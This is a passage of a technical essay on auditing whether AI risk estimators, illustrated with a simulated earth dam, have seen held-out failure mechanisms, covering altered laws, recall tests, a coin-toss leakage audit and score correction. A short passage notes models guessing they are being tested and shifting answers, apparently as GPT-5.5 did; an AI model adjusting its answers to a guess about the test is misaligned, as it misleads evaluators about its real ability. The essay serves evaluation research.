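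An estimator trained from scratch also can't read an English specification or a soil report, so someone has to convert the permitted knowledge into a form it can use, and that person may know about erosion. A good result would be only weak evidence about Scientist AI, because the short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing large model, which has already read nearly everything.

### Stopping the text at a date

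Training a model only on text from before some date excludes later discoveries if the text is dated correctly, but the dates are often wrong. A reprint of an old manual can include a modern preface, and an archived web page can keep its original date after someone has updated it. Outside testers usually have to rely on the cutoff date the developer reports.

Older science may imply a later result even when the dates are correct. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took 24 sets of quantitative relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the reported cutoff of every model they tested. They described the variables to the models and asked for formulas, without showing any measurements. A run passed if all its predictions fell within a set tolerance.

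GPT-6 Astra passed 23.6% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.2%, although none of the nine models reproduced an exact published formula. The weakest model passed none. When Zhao and colleagues altered the relations but kept the descriptions, all nine models scored zero. The successes therefore depended on knowledge of the real world rather than lucky guessing. The models may have inferred the relations from older physics, or some of the new results may have already been in their training data. Zhao and colleagues say that their date filter reduces contamination but can't rule it out.

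A cutoff date is nearly useless for internal erosion, because one early enough to exclude it would also exclude most of soil mechanics, which the estimator needs. Builders can instead hold out a mechanism that engineers first described after the model's cutoff. There may be few such mechanisms, and the estimator may still be able to infer them from older work. Builders would welcome an inference from general laws, but they would have to show that no early description of the mechanism reached the model.

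### Renaming the variables and changing the laws

The remaining remedy changes the world instead of the model. The mildest version replaces names with meaningless labels. *PhysGym* (2025) does something similar in stages. Its first level gives a model the full physical context and a description of each variable. The second replaces the context with "Unknown context."

On the dam, renaming hides less than it seems to. Soil starts to move when the seepage gradient exceeds a critical value, which for water flowing upwards through sand is

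$$i_c = \frac{G_s - 1}{1 + e}.$$

$G_s$ is the density of the grains relative to water, and $e$ is the volume of the gaps divided by the volume of the grains. For quartz sand with $G_s = 2.65$ and $e = 0.65$, the result is 1.0, the threshold in the simplified dam. After renaming, the specification might read

$$v_5 = \frac{v_3 - 1}{1 + v_4}, \qquad \text{and state 2 begins when } \frac{v_1}{v_2} > v_5 .$$

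Even with the word "erosion" removed, a soil engineer would recognise the formula at a glance, and a model that has read soil mechanics textbooks very likely would too. If $v_3$ is usually near 2.65, that is another clue, because quartz grains have that density. Builders can hide the number by changing the units, but the fraction will still have the same form.

They can go further and change the law. Suppose the bottom of the fraction becomes $(1+e)^{1.2}$. The critical gradient drops to about 0.90, the erosion rate rises to 0.016 a year and the total failure probability to 0.0176. The laboratory results have to change too, so that the permitted knowledge agrees with itself. Three kinds of estimator then give different answers:

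| Estimator | Familiar law | Altered law |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't account for erosion | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Remembers the textbook formula | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
| Uses the formula it received | 0.0055 | 0.0176 |
| *True probability* | 0.0055 | 0.0176 |

The second and third estimators are indistinguishable in the familiar world, but the second is too low by a factor of 3.2 in the altered one.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to physics. It altered the operators or constants of 12 well-known laws to make 108 new ones, and placed each in three experimental systems of increasing complexity. A model had to find the altered law by running its own experiments. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most did worse on laws with more alterations. In the simplest system, DeepSeek-R1 found 88.2% of the easy laws and 36.8% of the hard ones, while GPT-5 stayed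 near 90% at every difficulty level. In the most complex system, GPT-5 found only 40.3% of the hard laws. The hard laws are also more complicated, so the decline doesn't measure the loss of familiarity alone.

Zheng and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between preventing recall, staying relevant to real science and being able to produce many tasks. Rewritten versions of known laws leave room for recall, while wholly artificial equations prevent it but no longer resemble real phenomena. They present altered laws as the solution. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) objects that NewtonBench changes the parameters of each law but keeps its functional family. This may understate NewtonBench's changes to operators, but the objection applies fully to the altered dam. An estimator can still use the prior knowledge that water can carry soil away, because only the critical gradient is new.

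To remove that idea as well, the builders have to change what happens, not just when it happens. For example, they could draw a soil that hardens under steady flow and crumbles when the flow reverses. Probably no textbook describes such a soil, so the estimator would have to infer the danger from the rules and the laboratory results.

Models may remember a type of test even when its content is new. In *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli tested language models in January 2026 on CausalARC, a set of grid puzzles generated from causal models. OpenAI's o4-mini mentioned "ARC-style input/output" without prompting. They suggest that OpenAI had trained it on similar puzzles, though they acknowledge that this is speculation about closed models. If catastrophe tests become common, future models' training data will include descriptions of those too.

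| Remedy | What it removes | What survives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Most passages about erosion | Missed passages, indirect hints, general laws | A new pretraining run |
| Training from scratch | All outside text | Whatever the trainers build in | The result doesn't apply to a pretrained estimator |
| A cutoff date | Later discoveries | Earlier knowledge, anything it implies, misdated text | Suits only recently described mechanisms |
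| Renaming | Telltale words | The shape of equations and typical values | Very little |
| Altered constants or exponents | The remembered number | The idea of the mechanism | Some loss of realism |
| Invented mechanisms | The idea as well | General reasoning, familiarity with the type of test | A weaker link to real dams |

### Asking before the estimator sees the world

Whichever remedy the builders choose, they should ask for an estimate before showing the estimator any data. Suppose the estimator is told only that the test concerns a simulated earth dam, and it returns 0.0040. The logarithmic error is 0.32, compared with 1.30 for an estimator that misses erosion. If its estimate after seeing everything is 0.0055, about three quarters of the improvement over the estimator that misses erosion came from pretraining or luck, and only the rest can be attributed to the world's data and laws.

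Since a fixed guess will sometimes be close to the right answer, the builders should repeat this check for worlds with very different failure rates. They should also give the estimator information in stages, starting with the general description, then adding the permitted laws and laboratory tests, and finally the records of the test dam. Each stage needs a fresh copy of the estimator, so that an early guess doesn't influence a later one.

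Zhao and colleagues combined this check with altered laws. Their historical collection contains 20 sets of classic scientific relations, each with an altered twin that has the same inputs and the same instructions. These are GPT-6 Astra's results when it had to write the formula itself:

| Data available to the model | Runs passed, familiar law | Runs passed, altered law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 0% |
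| Four measurements chosen by the researchers | 100% | 20.0% |
| Its own choice of experiments | 100% | 95.0% |

With no data, the nine models passed between 20% and 60% of the runs with familiar laws and none with altered ones. The second row is the most useful for a catastrophe test. Someone who saw only the familiar laws would conclude that Astra needs four measurements to infer a law, but with altered laws, four were enough only a fifth of the time. Some alterations add terms that the original law lacks, so part of the gap may arise because the altered laws are more complex.

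The last row is more encouraging, because a strong model can learn to predict an unfamiliar world if it can run enough experiments. The model recovered the exact altered formula in only 1.7% of those runs, but a catastrophe estimate needs an accurate number, not the exact formula. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) likewise scores forecasts for experimental conditions the system hasn't tried. But the dam estimator can't experiment with erosion, so it is closer to the second row.

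It is less clear whether knowing the original law makes an altered version harder to recover. Zhao and colleagues think so, because with four measurements no model recovered the exact form of an altered classic law, while models recovered altered recent laws 8.9% of the time on average. But they altered the two collections in different ways. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no such effect. It added new terms to published laws, and models recovered the complete altered law about 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they could recite the original.

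An answer given before any data may also reflect a guess about the test. In an easier version of SciGame, the models were shown the familiar and the altered formula and had to choose between them. Without data, GPT-5.5 chose correctly in 31.7% of the runs where a classic law had been altered, while no other model exceeded 1.7%. It may have guessed that the researchers had changed the law. A dam estimator told to expect new causes of failure could similarly raise every estimate because of a guess about the test.

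This is another reason to include worlds that have the same notice but where nothing has changed. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses this kind of control, with one scene that follows normal physics and 14 that each change one law.

### Testing what the model has read

Builders can also test directly for what a model already knows. Huang and colleagues gave 14 models the input and output variables of 118 scientific problems, but no data, and asked for the best published formula. Each model had five attempts per problem, and a formula counted as recalled if at least three attempts matched its structure. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, recalled 44.1% of the 118 formulas.

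A positive result is fairly convincing. Another language model judged whether the formulas matched, and its agreement with a majority of human experts was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This was within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, partly because of the threshold. A model that produces the right formula in 30% of attempts will get at least three out of five right only about 16% of the time, so it will usually fail the test even though it can produce the formula. For the dam, it is better to ask a hundred times, in different words, what could make an embankment fail. If erosion never comes up, the model probably mentions it in less than about 3% of such answers.

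A model may also recognise something it can't recite. Huang and colleagues let the models experiment in simulated worlds based on the same laws. The models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of cases where all the models had recalled it, and in 61% of cases where none had. In the latter cases, they may have worked it out from the measurements, or they may have recognised a formula that fit. The builders want to know which happened, but the recall test can't distinguish the two.

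A *membership test* is narrower and checks only whether a particular passage was in the training data. It usually compares the probability the model assigns to the passage with the probability it assigns to comparable text that wasn't in the training data. The difference can be small, because a large model may have trained on the passage only once. If a test flags 60% of the passages that a model trained on and 50% of those it didn't, a flag multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training data by only 1.2.

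Such a test can also easily look better than it is. If the known training passages come from 2015 and the comparison passages from 2026, the test may be detecting the date from the style or subject. The builders should therefore measure its error rates on passages of the same age and type that they know were or were not in the training data. They can do this only if the developer has published that data or is willing to help.

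Even if a perfect membership test showed that a report on a dam failure was not in the training data, the model could still have learned the same facts from a summary, a lecture or a set of inspection forms. Builders should use membership tests to confirm a suspected exposure, and altered worlds to find out whether it matters.

### Should the estimator be allowed to use it?

Some would say this effort is misplaced because such an estimator should use scientific knowledge. A dam engineer who had never read about erosion would be incompetent. If a guardrail will rely on a pretrained model to judge real proposals, testing it without that model's knowledge means testing a system that nobody will deploy. Future disasters may also be new combinations of known processes, and broad scientific knowledge is the best preparation for recognising those.

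The opposing view is that using this knowledge voids any claim about unprecedented events. The test is supposed to show how a model performs when no description of the mechanism exists, and success with a famous mechanism, such as a dam failure the model has read about, is no evidence of that. A test built from well-documented dangers also can't show whether the model shares the blind spots of the engineers whose writing it has read.

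The two sides mean different things by "unprecedented". An event may be new to a particular system even though scientists understand how it would happen, as when a dam that has never eroded begins to erode. Or it may be something no one has thought of. A model can legitimately use knowledge of erosion to predict the first kind of event, but in a test of the second kind, that knowledge would let it succeed without the ability in question.

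The formula for the critical gradient is a law, so it is permitted knowledge whichever claim the builders make. A case study of a dam that failed when the gradient exceeded the critical value describes a mechanism, so it is permitted only if they make the narrower claim. The builders can't separate the formula from the case study inside a pretrained model, so they have to choose a world in which the case study doesn't help.

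| Test | Claim that a good score would support |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, internal erosion under its usual laws | It recognises a documented danger and estimates its rate in a new dam |
| The same model, with the law of soil movement altered | It follows the laws it receives when they conflict with what it has read |
| The same model, with a mechanism first described after its cutoff | It anticipates a danger that its sources didn't describe, if the dates are reliable |
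| The same model, with an invented mechanism drawn at random | It infers a danger that no text describes, from rules and measurements |
| A model trained from scratch, with internal erosion | That particular model can infer erosion without having read about it |

For a guardrail, the first and fourth tests matter most. The builders should run both on the same estimator and report the scores separately, because an average would hide poor performance on new mechanisms. Suppose the estimator's average logarithmic error is 0.2 on documented mechanisms and 1.1 on invented ones, where missing the mechanism entirely would give 1.3. Its probabilities are then accurate to within about 20% on dangers engineers have already described, but on new ones it is hardly better than an estimator that leaves them out.

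## Auditing the whole holdout and correcting the score

The checks so far, such as comparing builds or testing one feature at a time, cover only the leak routes that somebody thought of. The *swapped-mechanism test* can find leaks through other routes because it tests whether information reached the estimator by any route.

The estimator's scores alone can't settle this. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) examined a common check on AI forecasters, which treats better forecasts of earlier events as a sign that the model had read the outcomes. They applied it to five leading models, using only events whose outcomes came after each model's training data ended, so nothing could have leaked. The check still flagged four of the five. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their training, and this affects the scores in the same way as leakage. They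 prove that no number of scores can separate the two without some outside reference, which a coin toss can provide for a held-out mechanism.

### The swapped-mechanism test

For the dam, the test would go as follows:

1. **Prepare a pair.** The builders pick two mechanisms that fit the permitted knowledge equally well, such as internal erosion and a jammed spillway gate.
2. **Toss a coin.** An evaluator tosses it and tells only the builders which mechanism to hold out.
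3. **Build the training material.** The builders write the chosen mechanism into the simulator, design the world around it and then remove it by their usual procedure. They never build the other one, and neither acts in training.
4. **Train the estimator** as for a real test.
5. **Ask for a guess.** Before the estimator receives anything from the test world, the evaluator describes both mechanisms and asks which one the builders held out.
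6. **Repeat** with a new pair, a new toss and a newly trained estimator.

If nothing leaked, the estimator will be right about half the time. If it does clearly better, some information about the choice got through.

The toss has to come before the builders start work, because leaks arise while they design the world with a particular mechanism in mind. The test is useful only when the builders choose the mechanism before training, since a mechanism drawn after training can't leak into it.

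The estimator also has to get the same permitted knowledge whichever way the coin lands. If it gets laboratory soil tests only when erosion is the answer, it can guess correctly from information it is allowed to have. It should get both the soil tests and the gate-wear records every time.

A pretrained model may favour erosion because its training data contained more about it. The coin flip makes this bias harmless, since a model that always answers "erosion" will be right in about half of the runs.

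Clinical trials can use a similar check. Patients aren't supposed to know whether they are getting the real treatment or a sham, and researchers can test this by asking them to guess. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that most trials don't measure this. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, participants had to choose "active" or "sham", with no "uncertain" option, and give a reason. The trial used Bang's index, which for each group is the share of correct guesses minus the share of incorrect ones, so 0 is the score expected from chance.

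A forced choice suits the dam test too, because an estimator with only a faint clue might otherwise answer "don't know". The estimator's stated reason may help the builders find the leak, though it isn't always the real one. The builders need to look at both groups together, because an estimator that always says "erosion" scores +1 on Bang's index when erosion was the choice and −1 when the gate was.

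### How many pairs the audit needs

Suppose the estimator is right in 15 of 20 independent pairs. The probability of doing at least that well by luck is

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.021 ,$$

so at the usual 5% level, the builders should conclude that something leaked.

Small leaks are much harder to detect. If a leak lets the estimator guess correctly 60% of the time, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

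$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 150 .$$

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance.

| Accuracy that the leak allows | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 40 |
| 80% | about 18 |

With 20 pairs, an estimator with 60% accuracy gets 15 or more right only about one time in eight. Even a result of 10 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy of up to 70%, at 95% confidence, so a clean result from a small audit is weak evidence.

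The evaluator should fix the wording of the question in advance. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) warns that in privacy tests of AI models, choosing among several attacks or thresholds afterwards raises the real error rate. If the evaluator tries ten wordings with unrelated answers, there is about a 19% chance that at least one reaches 15 out of 20 by luck.

### Sharing one trained model

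Each independent pair needs its own training run. If each run took as much graphics-processor time as one of the FourCastNet networks in the cyclone experiment, 150 pairs would take 600 weeks. The builders could audit a smaller copy of the estimator, but finding no leakage effect there wouldn't rule one out in the full estimator. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found that leaked test answers raised the scores of larger language models more than those of smaller ones.

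Another option is to train one estimator on many worlds, with a separate coin toss for each. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) did something similar in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. They tested a training method that guarantees a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Checking such a guarantee normally takes hundreds of training runs. They instead tossed a coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it, trained once, and guessed the tosses from the model's behaviour. They prove that, for methods with this kind of guarantee, many tosses in one run are essentially as good as the same number of separate runs.

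An ordinary estimator has no such guarantee, but the chance calculation still holds. If nothing leaked, the guesses contain no information about the coins, so each guess is right with probability one half, independently of the others. The probability of getting at least 15 out of 20 right is therefore still 0.021.

Sharing a model makes the audit less reliable when something did leak, because the estimator may use the clue in most worlds or in none. If the correlation between any two correct guesses is 0.05, the results of 150 worlds vary as much as those of 150/(1 + 149 × 0.05), or about 18, independent pairs. The audit can easily miss the leak, and any estimate of the leak's size will be much less certain than it looks. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) lists this kind of interference among three reasons why one-run privacy audits fall short, and warns against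 using such audits as a "fig leaf".

Builders can test for interference before the main training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run. To check for interference, they took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on one experiment's data at a time, and measured the effect on the others. They found no significant interactions. The same check on benchmarks showed that leaking the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Similarly, training on one world where water carries soil away may raise a model's score on another. The builders must also make sure that a mechanism held out of one world doesn't act in another world's training data.

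### How far a small leak can go

When there are more than two candidates, Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how often anyone can guess correctly from a given amount of leaked information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain it with a simple argument in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*.

Suppose there are 64 equally likely mechanisms, so the uncertainty is 6 bits. If the estimator's guess carries $I$ bits of information about the mechanism, $6 - I$ bits of uncertainty remain after someone hears the guess. That person could remove the rest with two questions. Asking whether the guess is right settles at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, asking which of the other 63 is correct settles at most $\log_2 63$ bits, or just under 6. Therefore

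$$6 - I \le 1 + 6P_e , \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - P_e \le \frac{I + 1}{6} .$$

With one leaked bit, the estimator can be right at most 2/6, or about 33%, of the time. Without the rounding, the limit is about 31%. Most one-bit leaks allow much less:

| A leak of one bit | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| It halves the list, for example by showing whether water is involved | 3% |
| It names the mechanism in one training run out of six and otherwise reveals nothing | 18% |
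| It always names a mechanism and is right 31% of the time, with errors spread evenly | 31% |

The inequality also gives the minimum leak for a given accuracy. If an estimator picks the right mechanism out of 64 half the time, at least 2 bits have leaked. With only two mechanisms, the rounded formula is useless because its upper limit on accuracy is never below 100%. Under the exact version, 60% accuracy requires a leak of at least 0.03 bits.

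The leak may be large even if the estimator guesses poorly. The estimator can't have more information about the choice than the training signal contains, but it may use only part of that information. Fano's inequality also limits only how often the estimator can name the mechanism, and an estimator might get the failure probability right without naming it.

### Planting leaks to test the audit

A clean audit may mean that nothing leaked, or that the audit can't detect leaks. The builders can find out which by planting some leaks and checking whether the audit detects them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* makes the same point about privacy tests, whose sensitivity is unknown until someone tries them on known leaks.

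For the dam, the builders first make training material without either of the two mechanisms in mind. They then toss the coin and hide notes about the chosen mechanism in the log files. Because the rest of the material was made before the toss, any information about the toss can only come from the notes. The people running the audit shouldn't know which batches contain notes, as in LIGO's blind tests.

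Planted leaks can reveal unexpected blind spots in an audit. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used 74 language models that other researchers had trained with known amounts of leaked test material. Their audit compares a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, since a model that memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. It flagged six of the eight models trained on the original questions in the standard condition, and neither of two control models trained only on legitimate material. Two controls are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The audit also missed all eight models trained on the paraphrases, which Xiao and Cheng could detect only by comparing accuracy on the paraphrases with accuracy on newly written questions.

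An audit's sensitivity also depends on what it measures. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) injected a leak in increasing amounts and compared four measurements. One based on rare words or word fragments was the most sensitive, while the model's average prediction error barely changed until the leak dominated. Builders should therefore plant several kinds of leak, such as a note that names the mechanism, a revealing parameter range and an uneven sensor layout, and report which ones the audit missed.

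### How much of the score leakage could explain

A corrected score should approximate the score the estimator would have received without the leak. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) sets the same target for language models, and planting leaks of increasing size shows how far the actual score might be from that target.

Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a language model on the same text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes in one copy's training data, but the researchers removed those outcomes from the other's. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The leak made no significant difference on questions with no documents. One document per question lowered the error by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.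 With 64 documents, the error fell by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and by only 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

They also derived a formula for partial leaks. If the leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way from the honest answer to the truth, the remaining error is $(1 - w)$ times as large, and its square is $(1 - w)^2$ times as large. An honest squared error of $b_0$ therefore falls by

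$$b_0 - b_0(1 - w)^2 = b_0\,w(2 - w) .$$

Half the leaked information ($w = 0.5$) gives 75% of the full benefit. The formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model used less of the leaked information.

The same algebra works for the dam on a logarithmic scale. A leak that moves an estimator halfway from the estimate that misses erosion to the right one raises its estimate from 0.0015 to about 0.0029 and lowers its error from 1.30 to 0.65. If the builders score squared errors, the penalty falls by 75%, from 1.69 to 0.42. The plain logarithmic error only halves, so a partial leak improves that score less.

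To correct a real score, the builders need to know how the guesses in the swapped-mechanism test relate to the error in the estimates. Suppose they plant notes in different amounts and get these results:

| Notes planted | Correct guesses | Fall in average logarithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 85% | 0.60 |

In the actual audit, the estimator guesses correctly in 84 of 150 pairs, or 56%. Random guessing would get at least that many right about 8% of the time, so the result isn't significant. But the true accuracy could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A leak that allows 63% accuracy lowers the error by about 0.22, based on interpolating between the second and third rows of the table.

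If the estimator's measured average error is 0.60, its error without the leak could be as high as 0.82. An error of 0.60 means its estimates are typically off by a factor of 1.8, and an error of 0.82 means a factor of 2.3. An estimator that misses erosion is typically off by a factor of 3.7. The builders should report both the measured and the corrected error. The correction assumes that an accidental leak affects guesses and estimates in the same proportion as the planted notes, and it ignores the uncertainty in the table.

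### When only some worlds leaked

When only some of the worlds in a test have leaked, the crudest correction is to give the estimator no credit for those worlds. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applied this kind of correction to the scores of four language models. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from the highest of the four to the lowest. The method probably corrects too much, because a model might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without the leak.

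Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested more careful methods on the models described in *Hubble* (2025). These come in pairs with the same training, except that one model also saw test questions inserted at known rates. Its corrected score should match the clean model's score. Wei and colleagues simulated tests of 500 questions, 30% of them leaked. The table gives the typical error of the corrected score in percentage points, for heavily repeated leaks on a general knowledge benchmark.

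| Method | Random questions leaked | Easy questions leaked | Hard questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Give less weight to questions that probably leaked | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Predict a clean model's result for every question | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Use the prediction to the extent that a leak is likely | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When the leaks were random, the last method removed most of the error. When easy questions leaked, every correction made the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. Leaks in a dam test probably won't be random, since pretraining data covers famous mechanisms more than obscure ones. So the builders should estimate how hard the leaked worlds are before they choose a method.

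Estimating which questions leaked may take only a few planted examples. In Wei and colleagues' simulations, about ten were enough to calibrate the program that makes this estimate, but not the one that predicts a clean model's results. Even so, the first program did little better than chance on questions that had leaked only once. The inserted questions were also exact copies, so the results may not hold for clues like a sensor layout.

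### Leaks that the audit can miss

An estimator may contain information about the mechanism that direct questions don't reveal. *Hubble* reports that when a question's format differed from the leaked version, accuracy could fall as the number of leaked copies rose. A model may also have learned to refuse such questions. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) plants secret strings in language models and then trains the models to refuse requests for them, to measure what a limited number of questions misses. The evaluator can ask for the mechanism in several formats, or base a guess on the estimator's behaviour, as Steinke and colleagues did. For example, the evaluator could compare the probabilities a language model assigns to descriptions of each mechanism.

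The test also misses any leak that is the same for both mechanisms in the pair. Suppose the training signal reveals whether the held-out mechanism works through water inside the dam. The four original candidates form six pairs, and in four of them this clue identifies the held-out mechanism. It doesn't distinguish erosion from slope collapse, or the jammed gate from the landslide, so an audit using either of those pairs finds no leak. Drawing the pairs at random helps in this example, but no choice of pairs reveals a leak common to every candidate, such as always capping the training data at 80% of the danger threshold.

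Xiao and Cheng's leaderboard comparison has a similar limit. They found that switching from original to paraphrased questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 public models, but the ranking would also have stayed the same if all the models had gained equally from leaked questions.

A leak can also change the estimate without affecting the guess. If the reward penalises underestimates twice as heavily for sandy dams, the estimator may learn to raise its answer for sandy dams without connecting sand to erosion. The evaluator can look for such leaks with a second coin toss that sets the failure rate of the held-out mechanism at 0.004 or 0.0004, again before anyone builds the training material. The evaluator then also asks for the total failure probability before showing the test dam's records. If the answers tend to be higher when the coin picked the higher rate, something leaked. An estimator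 that raises all its answers equally will still pass, so the builders also need the constant-answer baseline.

For these reasons, a clean audit puts an upper bound on the size of certain leaks but, as Zhang and Stadie note, can't rule out leakage.

### What a report should disclose

To judge a test on held-out mechanisms, readers need to know how the builders ran it and what the audit could have missed. The right-hand column shows example entries for the dam.

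| Disclose | Example for the dam |
|---|---|
| The permitted knowledge and any notice to the estimator | Laws of seepage and soil movement, laboratory tests, drain records; a notice that new causes may act |
| How the builders chose the mechanism, and when | Random draw from a grammar of 360, before training |
| How they kept it out | Seepage gradient below 0.8 in every training dam, erosion code deleted |
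| What the estimator had read | The pretrained model used, and how often it named erosion before seeing any data |
| Results of the checks on single routes, including failures | Deletion comparison, single-feature detectors, constant-answer baseline |
| Contact and feedback | The evaluator's log, and the number of scored attempts |
| Pairs, training runs and shared models | 150 pairs, each with its own run; any abandoned runs |
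| The question and the threshold, with the date they were fixed | One forced choice, tested at the 5% level |
| All the guesses | 84 of 150 correct, with separate counts for each side of the coin |
| The smallest leak the audit could reliably detect | One that allows 60% accuracy, with 80% power |
| Planted leaks | The kinds and doses, and which ones the audit missed |
| Raw and corrected scores | Average logarithmic error of 0.60, possibly 0.82; 1.30 for an estimator that misses erosion |
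| The assumption behind the correction | Accidental leaks affect guesses and estimates in the same proportion as planted notes |
| Known blind spots | Leaks common to all candidates, and knowledge that the estimator doesn't express |
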